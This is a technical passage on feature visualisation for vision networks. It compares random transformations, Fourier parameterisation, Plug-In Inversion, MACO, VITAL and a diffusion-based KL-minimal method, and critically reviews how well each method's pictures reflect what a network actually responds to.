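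A tutorial for Lucid optimises another channel of InceptionV1 for 512 steps and also prints how strongly the channel responds at the end of each run. Without transformations the score is 2,420. Jitter of two pixels lowers it to 1,853, a loss of 23%, and a much stronger set of transformations lowers it to 1,196, a loss of 51%. The default settings give 1,151. Each figure comes from one run, so small differences mean little, but requiring robustness clearly lowers the activation. Some of the lost activation depended on exact alignment with the grid, a dependence the experimenter wants to remove. One cannot tell from the score whether the rest came from a real feature that the transformations disrupted.

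The default transformations vary between recipes. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, allows twice as much rotation and scaling as the recipe in the 2017 article, but half as much shifting.

| Recipe | Padding | First shift | Scale | Rotation | Second shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Feature Visualization* | 16 | up to 16 | 0.95 to 1.05 | up to 5° | up to 8 |
| Lucid notebook, mild | 2 | up to 1 | 0.91 to 1.10 | up to 5° | none |
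| Lucid tutorial, strong | 16 | up to 8 | 0.80 to 1.19 | up to 10° | up to 2 |
| Lucent default | 12 | up to 8 | 0.90 to 1.10 | up to 10° | up to 4 |

The maximum angles also don't show how often large rotations occur. The strong Lucid setting draws from a list of 70 angles that repeats the small ones, so about 70% of draws fall between −2 and 1 degrees. Lucent's list gives no rotation in 6 of 26 draws. Repeating small values lets an experimenter include an occasional large rotation while keeping the typical copy close to the original.

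### Setting the range

The spacing of the network's grid gives a rough lower limit for jitter. To cover every alignment, the number of possible shifts must be at least the distance in input pixels between neighbouring activations. In InceptionV1, that distance is 16 pixels in the layers that Lucid's examples use and 32 in the last convolutional layers. Jitter of up to 8 pixels either way gives 17 positions and jitter of up to 16 gives 33, so these settings just cover the two spacings, although Olah and colleagues do not give this as their reason. Less jitter is often enough. Natekar and colleagues needed only two or three pixels for their tumour networks, probably because the finest patterns depend on the earliest strides, which are small.

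The upper limit depends on how much movement the unit tolerates. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, measured this for whole layers of an ImageNet classifier. They shifted five photographs vertically, scaled them and rotated them by varying amounts. For each version, they computed the distance between the layer's activations on the original and altered photographs, and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct class.

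Small transformations greatly changed the first layer's activations. They changed those of the seventh layer, near the output, much less, and roughly in proportion to the size of the shift or scaling. The class probability was stable under shifts and scaling but generally not under rotation, except for objects that look similar when turned, such as an entertainment centre. This may be partly because Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on varied crops and mirror images of each photograph but not on rotated ones.

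These results suggest using rotation cautiously at every depth, and shifts and scaling more freely in later layers. But they come from only five photographs and one network, and the first-layer result is easy to misread because the distance compares activations position by position. Shifting a photograph moves an edge detector's response to a different position, which counts as a large change even if the detector responds just as strongly. The measurement therefore applies to a single neuron. A shift matters much less for a whole channel, because the experimenter adds up the activations at all positions.

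To choose the range of rotations, an experimenter can take the photographs that most activate the unit under study, rotate them by 2, 5, 10 and 20 degrees, and note where the activation starts to fall steeply. Larger rotations would penalise real examples of the feature along with the noise. The same test works for shifts and scaling.

### A unit that prefers horizontal edges

A simple example shows how too much rotation erases a feature. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for a horizontal edge and falls steadily as the edge tilts, reaching 0 at 20 degrees. The program rotates the image by a random angle, with every angle in the range equally likely. The table gives the average activation for three edges.

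| Rotation range | Horizontal edge | Tilted by 10° | Tilted by 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Up to 5° | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Up to 10° | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Up to 20° | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Up to 45° | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

With rotations of up to 5 degrees, the horizontal edge loses little activation and still scores well above the other two. At 20 degrees, it scores barely higher than the slightly tilted edge. At 45 degrees, all three edges score the same, so the objective no longer favours horizontal edges.

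The program still produces a picture, but the picture can be misleading. Each step strengthens whatever is horizontal in the rotated copy, which is a different direction in the stored image each time. Over a long run, edges at many angles build up in the image. A viewer might see rings or a tangle of lines and conclude that the unit detects curves or responds to edges in any direction, when the rotation range actually produced these patterns.

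Scaling can hide a preference for a particular size in the same way. If a unit responds to dots 8 pixels wide but not to dots 10 pixels wide, random scaling by up to 25% makes the two sizes hard to tell apart. Large shifts can hide a preference for a particular position, which matters for networks whose inputs always have the same layout.

### Rotating through a full circle

In *Towards interpreting computer vision based on transformation invariant optimization*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) rotated the image through a full turn, in 36 steps of 10 degrees, while visualising classes of ResNet50. Their program optimises the image until the network's confidence in the target class exceeds a set level. Then it rotates the image by 10 degrees, crops whatever falls outside the square, fills the gaps with black and optimises again. It stops when the image passes a series of transformation tests.

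Unlike the 2017 recipe, which discards the transformed copy, this procedure keeps each rotation in the stored image. Over a full turn, only the circle that fits inside the square, about 79% of the area, is never cut off. If the rotation blends neighbouring pixels, as is usual, each turn also blurs the image slightly, and the next round of optimisation has to restore any fine detail. The method therefore combines rotation with repeated smoothing, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

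Without rotation, the images for "soccer ball", "Persian cat" and "laptop" contained the familiar high-frequency patterns. With rotation, the soccer ball image showed the edges of hexagons, like the ball's panels. The hexagons appeared with every starting shade of grey that Li and colleagues tried, from black to white. They also report a basketball's surface texture, a golf ball's pits and a maze's paths. For these pictures they started from black and inverted the colours afterwards to make the details visible. ResNet50 no longer recognised the inverted images as the target class, so the published pictures are not the ones that activated the network.

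They then compared three classifiers. VGG19 also produced hexagons for the soccer ball and pits for the golf ball, but InceptionV3 produced textures of short dashes that looked like neither. The dashes reminded them of grass, which covers both soccer pitches and golf courses, so they suspected that InceptionV3 had learned to associate grass with balls.

To test this, they gave all three networks photographs of grass, which has no class of its own in ImageNet. InceptionV3 classified almost all of them as balls, most often golf balls, while ResNet50 and VGG19 tended to classify them as animals that often appear on grass. They then covered the ball in photographs of soccer balls with a blank square. In one example, ResNet50's top prediction changed from "soccer ball" with 100% confidence to "fountain" with 5%. For the same masked photograph, VGG19's top prediction was "hare" and InceptionV3's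 was "golf ball". They report that InceptionV3 classified most of the masked photographs with grass as some kind of ball.

The follow-up is more convincing than the picture that prompted it, because it used photographs and could have contradicted the guess. But the test is small, and the paper shows three examples for each experiment. The blank square also differed between networks. It was black for two of them but mid-grey for InceptionV3, whose inputs use a different scale. InceptionV3 classified most uncovered balls correctly, so the grass may contribute to its answer without being the main basis for it.

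The evidence for the visualisation method itself is thinner. Li and colleagues named eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used three networks. They judged the pictures themselves, knowing the target class, and did not test whether other people could recognise anything. The choice of classes also favours the method. Soccer balls, basketballs, golf balls and bubbles are round, and a pattern of regular hexagons looks the same after every 60-degree turn. Zeiler and Fergus found that classifications stay the same under rotation mainly for symmetrical objects, so rotation through a full turn is likely to work worse for things that have a usual way up.

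### Brain scans

Brain scans need different settings because a structure's position carries information. *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* used scans that software had already warped to fit a standard brain template. Each part of the brain therefore appears in roughly the same place in every scan, so training does little to make networks tolerate large shifts or rotations. Terms also vary between fields, and this study uses "jitter" for a random change in brightness and "translation" for a shift.

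The researchers trained one network to classify people's sex from three-dimensional scans and two others to detect artificial lesions in flat slices. One set of lesions was blurred circles and the other was sharp squares. Because the researchers had drawn the lesions, they knew what a correct visualisation should contain. By the third layer, the pictures showed nearly square rectangles for the square lesions and a honeycomb of round shapes for the circular ones. The sex classifier reached 92% accuracy, but its pictures remained unclear.

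The researchers suggest that the sex classifier needed more training data, but its task may also depend on differences spread over the whole brain, which no small, recognisable shape would capture. A setting that works for a compact pattern with a known shape may therefore produce nothing readable for a diffuse difference.

Combining transformations also had side effects. Random crops enlarged and smoothed the pattern, and random brightness changes softened some of the border artefacts that larger rotations caused.

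### Game-playing and robot agents

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found no setting that worked for the deeper layers of a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Feature visualisation gave only featureless clouds of colour for these layers, although its results for the first layer were comparable to those from an ImageNet classifier. Neither larger nor smaller jitter helped. The researchers considered rotation and scaling less appropriate because the game's images never appear tilted or resized.

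The game's small images and fixed layout also limit how much jitter makes sense. The network receives images of 64 by 64 pixels, so the 8 pixels of jitter used for a middle layer are 12.5% of the width, compared with about 4% for a 224-pixel photograph. The character is always in the centre, and two small squares in the top left corner show its speed. Some features detect both the speed shown in that corner and an unrelated object elsewhere, and a large shift would mix up the two.

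Hilton and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because the game is simple enough to play by recognising small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts work on the game's images but give unpredictable results on the much wider range of images that an optimiser can create. Retraining the network with more varied graphics did not solve the problem, so this explanation remains unconfirmed. The checkerboard patterns that jitter usually removes are unlikely to be the main cause, because Hilton and colleagues had designed the network with pooling windows that do not overlap, to avoid uneven gradients.

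Real game images did reveal recognisable features in the same network, including coins and circular saws. When the researchers edited the weights to remove the saw feature, the share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. A shapeless visualisation is therefore weak evidence that a network has no understandable features.

Transformations helped more with agents that control simulated robot arms, although some high-frequency patterns from the strides remained. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* applies random scaling, shifts and blurring to the stored image, as Li and colleagues do with rotation. The shifts and blurring accumulate over 20 steps, so the image can drift and soften. This would not happen if the program transformed a new copy each time.

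### Learned features and concept directions

*SALVE* (2025) applies nearly the same transformations to directions in a layer's activations. It pads the image with 16 pixels of mid-grey, shifts it by up to 8 pixels, scales and rotates it at random, and crops it to 224 pixels. It also penalises total variation and large pixel values. For a sparse-autoencoder feature associated with golf balls, the image developed from noise into circles and then into objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture. The autoencoder takes its input from a layer that averages each channel over all positions, so shifting a pattern has little effect on the feature.

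*Probing the Probes* uses Lucent's default transformations on ResNet50 to visualise concept directions, which a simple classifier learns from 50 images that contain a concept and 50 that do not. The researchers found the pictures hard to interpret, but many contained exaggerated parts of the concept alongside its usual surroundings, such as roads with cars, water with boats, and grass or hay with horses. When they trained the directions on outlines of the objects instead of whole images, less of the background appeared. Here the background helps show what the direction has picked up, so an experimenter who kept changing the settings until it disappeared would hide a real problem.

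The pictures were less informative about position. Another method showed that the direction for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. Directions trained to ignore position relied on the corners much less, yet for most types of direction, the pictures looked similar with or without this training. The study does not test whether the random transformations contributed to that similarity. Repeating some runs with less shifting and rotation is a sensible check when position might matter.

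### Symptoms and adjustments

Optimisation can also fail by producing a plain grey image. This happened in the Lucent tutorial in a run without transformations, and starting from noise with more variation fixed it. Lucent's developers think the optimiser sometimes cannot find a better image close to a nearly uniform start, especially without transformations. Input values in the wrong range can also spoil every picture. The original InceptionV1 takes values from −117 to 138, so Lucent includes a function that converts values from its usual range of 0 to 1.

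The causes in the table are the first to check, and several can occur together. It is best to change one setting at a time and keep the same random start, because a new start can change the picture as much as a new setting can.

| Symptom in the image | Likely cause | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard or fine speckle everywhere | Too little jitter for the network's grid, or too few steps | Increase jitter until it covers the grid spacing, and run for longer |
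| Fine texture that survives strong jitter | The unit may respond to this texture at every position | Look for the texture in real images that activate the unit before suppressing it |
| Bars or odd patterns along the borders | Empty strips left by shifts and rotations | Pad with grey or a reflection of the image, and trim the final picture |
| Soft shapes without sharp edges | Repeated blending of pixels, often because the program transforms the stored image | Transform a new copy at each step, and reduce rotation and scaling |
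| Rings, or edges at every angle | Rotation wider than the unit tolerates | Reduce the range to what real examples of the feature tolerate |
| Weak or smeared pattern for a single neuron | Shifts larger than the pattern the neuron detects | Reduce jitter, or maximise the whole channel |
| Plain grey image | The optimiser cannot improve on a nearly uniform start | Start from stronger noise, and turn transformations on |
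| Clouds of colour at every setting | The network may have learned from a narrow range of images | Use real images from the network's own task |
| Poor pictures for every unit, and wrong answers on ordinary photographs | Input values on the wrong scale | Apply the scaling that the network used in training |
| A clear object with an unexpected background | The network may rely on the background | Keep the settings, and test photographs of the background alone |

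## Combining transformations with other constraints

Random transformations work best on older networks. According to *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and on recent classifiers the images stay unreadable no matter how many are used. Researchers therefore combine transformations with a second constraint, usually one that adds information about what photographs look like. This makes the images easier to recognise, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the recognisable parts came from the network.

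### Why large networks need more than transformations

Fel and colleagues made ten pictures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, describing each picture as a sum of waves, as in the 2017 recipe. They averaged the strength of every wave and found that the pictures had far more energy in fine detail than the average ImageNet photograph. Older networks such as VGG did not produce this excess. Fel and colleagues suggest that the recipe's built-in preference for coarse waves stops working in very deep networks, though they do not test this directly.

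Transformations still help on such networks. Fel and colleagues compared pictures made with and without Lucid's transformations on FlexiViT, another vision transformer. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images by their activations in a late layer of a classifier. A lower FID means the pictures are statistically closer to photographs. Transformations lowered the FID from 312.5 to 259.0, a real improvement, though the pictures were still far from natural. Transformations also lowered the average class score from 12.4 to 3.2.

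Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, had more success with the same combination of waves and random transformations. They ran it for 1,000 steps on three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. All four networks produced red-and-black spots for "ladybug" and orange-and-black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's pictures were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute this to the way transformers combine information from the whole image, but excess fine detail could also be responsible. Ladybirds and monarch butterflies are easy cases because they have distinctive colours and textures. The older method can therefore still work for some classes in a large network, even if it is unreliable overall.

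### Fourier parameterisation

Any digital image is a sum of waves of different lengths and directions, each with a strength and a phase. Fourier parameterisation lets the optimiser adjust these waves instead of the pixels. The image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where *z* holds the numbers that the optimiser adjusts, *w* gives each wave a fixed weight and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts the waves into pixels. Coarse waves get large weights and fine waves small ones, because coarse waves are much stronger in natural images.

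The weights control how fast each wave grows. A wave's strength is *c* = *wz*, where *w* is its weight and *z* is the parameter being optimised. By the chain rule, the gradient for *z* is *w* times the gradient for *c*, and a step in *z* changes *c* by *w* times as much, so under plain gradient ascent *c* changes in proportion to *w*². If one wave has a weight of 1 and another a weight of 1/16, the first grows 256 times as fast when their gradients for *c* are equal. Adam rescales each gradient to a similar size, which removes one factor of *w* and leaves a ratio of about 16.

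Colours need separate treatment. Where a photograph is bright in red, it is usually bright in green and blue as well. For *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and gave the optimiser three new colour coordinates that vary independently. They used a Cholesky decomposition, which finds a matrix *L* such that $LL^{\top}$ equals the table of covariances between the colours. With only two colours, each with a variance of 1, and a correlation of 0.9, the matrix is

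$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 0.44 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A step in the first coordinate raises both colours almost equally, which mainly changes brightness. A step in the second changes only one colour, and by less than half as much. Strong colour contrasts, such as the coloured speckle in unconstrained images, therefore grow more slowly than changes in brightness.

Olah and colleagues could not decide whether this parameterisation is a regulariser or only a faster way to optimise. In principle, it affects only speed, because as long as no weight is zero, the optimiser can still reach every image and the images with the highest activation stay the same. Ordinary gradient ascent also kept improving as they made the run exponentially longer, so a long enough run might produce the same pictures. But a unit's activation has many peaks, and changing how fast each wave is adjusted can change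 which peak a run reaches. When they turned off every other constraint, the parameterisation still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns.

The difference matters less in practice than it seems, because every run stops. After 2,560 steps, a slowly growing wave is still weak, and the picture looks much as it would if a penalty had suppressed that wave. The excess of fine detail on vision transformers fits this account, since the weights slow the growth of fine waves but cannot stop it if the gradient keeps strengthening them.

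The parameterisation's frequency weights reduce fine detail of every kind, while transformations penalise patterns that depend on an exact position. The images look natural partly because the parameterisation uses the typical balance of spatial frequencies and colours in photographs. These statistics contain no information about objects, so any wings or wheels in an image did not come from them.

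### Plug-In Inversion

In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) removed every explicit penalty and made pictures of class outputs using only changes to the image, which they call augmentations. They used jitter, random changes of colour, and a schedule that starts from a small patch and enlarges it.

The colour change, ColorShift, applies

$$\text{ColorShift}(x) = \sigma x - \mu$$

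to each colour channel separately. The program draws μ evenly between −1 and 1 and σ from $e^{-1}$ to $e^{1}$, so it can reduce a colour's contrast to 37% or raise it to 272%. At each step, it averages the classification loss over as many as 32 differently coloured copies of the image. This extends transformation robustness from position to colour.

For a picture 224 pixels wide, the schedule works as follows:

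1. Start with a patch of random noise 28 pixels wide.
2. Enlarge the patch to 42 pixels and surround it with new noise to make 56.
3. Optimise for 400 steps, with a new jitter and new colours at each step.
4. Enlarge and surround the result again, adding 28 pixels to the width each time, until the seventh stage reaches 224.

Enlarging the patch establishes the overall structure before the details, and adding noise around the patch keeps the main object near the centre. Without this centring, parts of the object tended to scatter towards the edges, because the networks respond to them at any position.

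Ghiasi and colleagues tested ColorShift with total variation penalties of different strengths on a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Without ColorShift, a weak penalty left noise and a strong one blurred the picture. With ColorShift, the strength hardly mattered, and the penalty could even be removed. They conjecture that unnatural colours force the optimiser to find meaningful content because realistic colours alone can no longer produce a high score.

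The same settings worked on convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks built from fully connected layers. Ghiasi and colleagues tested the pictures on a range of other classifiers. For pictures from one vision transformer, these classifiers chose the intended class 77.0% of the time on average, compared with 35.2% for an older method that combines jitter with penalties on total variation and large pixel values. For a fully connected network, the older method was slightly ahead, with 51.3% against 49.2%. The paper includes no test with human viewers.

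The colours look unnatural because the method deliberately makes them uninformative. Any natural look comes from the shapes and their arrangement. The schedule supplies part of that arrangement, so a centred object is not evidence that the network prefers centred objects. ColorShift can also hide a real colour preference, just as wide rotation can hide a preference for horizontal edges. If a unit distinguishes red apples from green ones, strong random colour changes will make that hard to see.

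Ghiasi and colleagues used their pictures as starting points for DeepInversion, an earlier method, to restore natural colours. Many convolutional networks store the average and variance of each channel's activations from training. DeepInversion penalises a picture when the averages and variances of the activations it produces differ from the stored ones. The resulting pictures kept most of the original layout and gained realistic colours and textures. Vision transformers do not normally store these values, so this step does not work for them.

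### MACO: fixed wave strengths

Magnitude Constrained Optimization (MACO), the method of Fel and colleagues, turns the preference for natural wave strengths into a strict rule. It writes each wave as a strength *r* and a phase φ, sets *r* to the average strength of that wave in ImageNet photographs, and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_T\big[a\big(T(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big].$$

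The optimiser can move the crests of the waves to form edges, but it cannot add energy to fine detail. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly from phase. An image with natural wave strengths but random phases contains no objects and looks like a cloudy texture.

MACO uses two transformations. It adds random noise to the pixel values, then takes a random crop and resizes it. The crop covers about 25% of the image on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The network therefore receives the image at a much wider range of positions and scales than in the 2017 recipe, although MACO uses fewer kinds of transformation.

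Fel and colleagues measured how much each part of their method contributes by removing the parts one after another on FlexiViT. The mask makes areas transparent if the optimisation changed them little. The distance to class photographs measures how far each picture's activations in the network's intermediate layers are from those of real images of its class.

| Version | FID | Distance to class photographs | Class score |
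|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 211.0 | 571.7 | 5.1 |
| Without the mask | 208.1 | 617.9 | 5.1 |
| Without the mask or crops | 299.2 | 680.1 | 8.2 |
| Without the mask, crops or noise | 324.5 | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, with transformations | 259.0 | 673.3 | 3.2 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 312.5 | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Without transformations, MACO is slightly worse than Fourier parameterisation on FID and slightly better on the distance to class photographs. Fixing the wave strengths barely limits the class score, which reaches 11.7 compared with 12.4. Evidently, an optimiser can still find unnatural-looking images that strongly excite the network when every wave has a natural strength. Most of MACO's improvement appears only when crops are added. The table does not show whether the same crops would have helped the Fourier images as much, because the two methods used different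 transformations.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether MACO's pictures help people predict what a network responds to. They showed participants two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and asked which copy would activate a class output more. One group saw pictures made with Fourier parameterisation, two saw MACO pictures, one with the mask and one without, and a control group saw no pictures. After excluding 17 people who scored significantly below chance, they analysed answers from the remaining 174. Each person answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes in three networks.

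MACO pictures multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without the mask and 2.0 with it, compared with the control group. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than the control group. This is good evidence that MACO pictures are more useful for these class outputs. But a participant who recognises a hot dog can answer correctly by choosing the copy in which the hot dog is still visible. The study does not show whether the pictures would help with an inner unit whose feature has no familiar name.

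Results on the task also depend on where the covers go. In a pilot with 42 people, the control group answered 83% of the questions correctly without any pictures, because one cover often fell on the background. Fel and colleagues changed the placement for the main study.

The MACO paper acknowledges that some informative pictures may need wave strengths that differ from those of natural images. For example, a unit that detects a regular fence responds to stripes of one width. A picture of these stripes concentrates its energy in a few waves, but MACO spreads the energy over all waves in fixed proportions. Its picture of the unit will therefore contain other textures, even if the unit ignores them.

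### VITAL: matching activations to photographs

In *VITAL*, Gorgun and colleagues adjust an image until the network's activations resemble those that real photographs produce, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For a class output, they compare the image with 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they use the 50 crops that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.

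The program compares activations channel by channel in several layers. For each channel, it sorts the activations from each reference photograph from lowest to highest, then averages the sorted lists. The lowest average becomes the target for the position with the lowest activation in the new image, the second lowest average becomes the target for the position with the second lowest activation, and so on. The program then reduces the squared difference between the activations and their targets.

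Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations of 3.0, 3.9, 3.2 and 3.5 in the new image, and the averaged list from the photographs is 0, 0.5, 1 and 4. The targets are then 0, 4, 0.5 and 1. The program leaves the strongest response almost unchanged and pushes the other three down. In photographs, a channel that detects eyes is usually active in only a few places, so VITAL's targets discourage the repeated copies of an object that fill many other visualisations.

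Visualising inner units requires an additional step, because a photograph that activates an ear detector may also contain grass. Gorgun and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit under study, so the grass has little influence on the picture. They calculate the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's activation back through the network.

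The program applies jitter at every step and, in some settings, weak penalties on total variation and large pixel values. Gorgun and colleagues varied the layers, the penalties, the reference photographs and the source of the relevance scores, but did not test the method without jitter, so the effect of jitter is unknown. The images look natural mainly because of the reference photographs. Matching only early layers reproduced colours and textures, and matching deeper layers added shapes but also more high-frequency noise.

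Gorgun and colleagues made three pictures per ImageNet class with each method and checked whether the studied network assigned them to the intended class. They also used CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with captions, to pick one of the 1,000 class names for each picture. The last row shows CLIP's accuracy on real photographs that the studied network classified correctly.

| Method | Transformations | ResNet50, own class | ResNet50, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own class | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
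|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier | Noise and random crops | 21.3% | 6.7% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| MACO | Noise and random crops | 29.4% | 12.9% | 24.9% | 17.5% |
| Plug-In Inversion | Jitter, colour changes, enlargement | 100% | 17.5% | 100% | 38.5% |
| DeepInversion | Jitter | 100% | 29.9% | n/a | n/a |
| VITAL | Jitter | 99.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% | 56.0% |
| Photographs | None | n/a | 69.1% | n/a | 65.8% |

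VITAL's 99.9% on ResNet50 is less impressive than it looks, because ResNet50 calculates its class scores from the average of each channel in the last layer that VITAL matches. A perfect match would give every channel the same average as in the 50 photographs, and therefore the same average class scores. Since the network classifies most photographs of a class correctly, accuracy close to 100% follows almost automatically. The CLIP results, where VITAL has a clear lead, are more informative because the program did not optimise for CLIP.

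The low figures for the older methods also need caution. The supplement to *VITAL* shows that the Fourier baseline used MACO's noise and crops instead of the small shifts, rotations and changes of scale in the 2017 recipe. It also used MACO's learning rate of 1.0, which is twenty times the rate in that recipe. The 21.3% therefore does not measure how well the 2017 recipe works on ResNet50.

MACO's result in the later comparison is also puzzling. The studied network recognised only 29.4% of the MACO pictures, whereas six other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of those that Fel and colleagues made from a related network, ResNetV2. Differences in settings probably account for much of the gap. When Gorgun and colleagues raised the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, MACO pictures became easier for people to read, but the network's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%.

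A test by Gorgun and colleagues on 90 inner units raises similar doubts. They compared how strongly each unit responded to synthetic pictures and to its 50 most activating photographs. A randomly chosen synthetic picture activated the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph from this set about 56% of the time for VITAL, 31% for Fourier and 26% for MACO. Methods that maximise activation should normally produce stronger responses than photographs do, so the baselines may not have been well tuned for these units.

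### The human studies of VITAL

Gorgun and colleagues asked 58 volunteers to judge the pictures in three ways. In the first part, for each of ten classes, participants saw the class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched it. In the second, they saw photographs that strongly activate an inner unit and rated how well pictures from VITAL and MACO matched those photographs. In the third, they saw a picture without a label and described it in a word or short phrase. The researchers used a text model to measure how similar each description was to the true class name.

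VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods in the first two parts. In the third, its median similarity score was more than 0.2 higher than DeepInversion's or MACO's. Even its weaker pictures scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

The third part is the most convincing because participants had no hint of the answer. As Gorgun and colleagues note, a class name gives away what the viewer should look for. The second part has a different weakness. It scores pictures on how closely they resemble photographs that activate the unit, and VITAL builds its pictures from the same kind of photograph. A method could score well by copying the background the photographs share.

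In a second study, 42 people did the same task as in the MACO study, choosing which of two partly covered photographs would activate a unit more. This second study used four class outputs and nine inner units of ResNet50.

| Method | Class outputs | Inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | n/a |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

The gaps are much smaller than in the ratings. Participants who saw the Fourier pictures answered about nine out of ten questions correctly, although the network had recognised only 21.3% of such pictures. There was no control group without pictures, and the MACO pilot shows that people can sometimes do well on this task without them. VITAL's pictures are clearly easier to recognise, but the evidence that they help people predict a network's behaviour is weaker.

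### The KL-minimal method

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues criticised hand-made constraints in general. They argue that constraints such as a smoothness penalty bring outside biases into the picture. Maximising *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*) gives the same image as finding the most probable image under

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{a(x)}\, e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor replaces *p*(*x*) in the first section's formula. With a total variation penalty, for example, smooth images count as likely.

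Transformation robustness also fits this formula. Maximising the average activation over transformed copies, *F*(*x*), is the same as maximising *a*(*x*) minus the penalty *a*(*x*) − *F*(*x*), the average activation lost when the image is transformed. Unlike total variation, this penalty depends on the network under study. The experimenter still decides which transformations should not matter, but does not specify what the image should look like. Transformations are therefore less open to the charge of outside bias than smoothness penalties or natural wave strengths are.

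Zhou and colleagues also object to showing only the single best image, because the most probable image can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if an image is random noise, with each of 155,000 pixel values drawn from a bell curve centred on grey, the most probable image is plain grey, but in practice no draw looks like it. They also describe a feature whose strongest pictures show a tennis ball, while pictures with lower activation show the lines and green surface of a court, which the single best image would miss.

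Their alternative is to choose a whole distribution of images *q* that stays as close as possible to the distribution of natural images *p*, while reaching a required average activation *m*:

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[a(x)] \ge m.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(*q*/*p*) over images drawn from *q*, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The constraint is "soft" because individual images may fall below *m*. Subtracting β times the average activation from the divergence and setting the derivative with respect to *q*(*x*) to a constant gives log(*q*/*p*) = β*a*(*x*) + constant, so *q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*)*e*^{β*a*(*x*)}, which is the formula from the first section. A larger *m* requires a larger β.

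In practice, a diffusion model stands in for *p*. It turns noise into realistic images by removing the noise in many small steps. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates the gradient of the unit's activation and moves the image slightly in that direction. The procedure uses no random transformations. The images look natural because the diffusion model was trained on ImageNet.

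Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a large vision model, and it scored better than MACO on two automatic measures of image quality. Clean, realistic images score well on such measures, and a diffusion model learns to produce images of that kind. Human ratings also favoured the method, but they came from only four people. One rated it 3.57 and MACO 1.02, while for the other three the differences were 0.13, 0.34 and 0.42.

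It is also unclear whether the baseline labelled MACO was actually MACO. An appendix expands the acronym differently and describes the method as optimising pixels directly, whereas MACO optimises phases. If that description is accurate, the comparison did not include the fixed wave strengths that define MACO.

### Natural look and faithfulness

The KL-minimal method still relies on outside assumptions, but they come from a large model trained on photographs instead of a simple, visible constraint. When Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces, one quality measure fell from 0.58 to 0.48 and the other hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow or biased model can distort the explanation. The network and its features were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the diffusion model.

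They also measured the trade-off for a single feature. As they raised its average activation from 6.2 to 10.3 and then 16.2, the distance between the generated images and the diffusion model's ordinary output rose from 29.7 to 49.5 and then 64.7. For comparison, two sets of ordinary output were only 0.32 apart. The images that gave stronger evidence of what activates the feature were therefore less natural, even though the method was designed to balance the two.

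*VITAL* shows how much a picture can depend on its reference photographs. When Gorgun and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy on the pictures fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively. The studied network still assigned at least 99.8% of the pictures to the intended class. Its classification therefore cannot show which parts of a picture matter, because it stayed the same while the pictures changed a good deal.

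Gorgun and colleagues visualised the class "agaric", a type of mushroom, with and without relevance scores for class outputs. The standard version, without the scores, shows a whole mushroom. Adding them leaves mainly the cap and the colour of its spores. The stem makes the picture easier to recognise, but it seems to contribute little to the network's decision. They describe this as a trade-off between human interpretability and faithfulness to the network's reasoning.

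A weaker constraint does not always produce a more faithful image. Checkerboard artefacts do not come from outside photographs, and some pressure towards natural images helps to remove them. But the same pressure can add a detail that the network ignores, such as a stem, or remove an unnatural pattern that the network uses.

A detail is therefore weaker evidence about the network if the constraint could have supplied it. Natural colours in a VITAL picture are weak evidence, because the reference photographs have them too. An object's shape in a Fourier or MACO picture is stronger evidence, because average wave strengths contain no shapes. When the constraint is a diffusion model, that model may have supplied much of the form of even a complete and convincing object.

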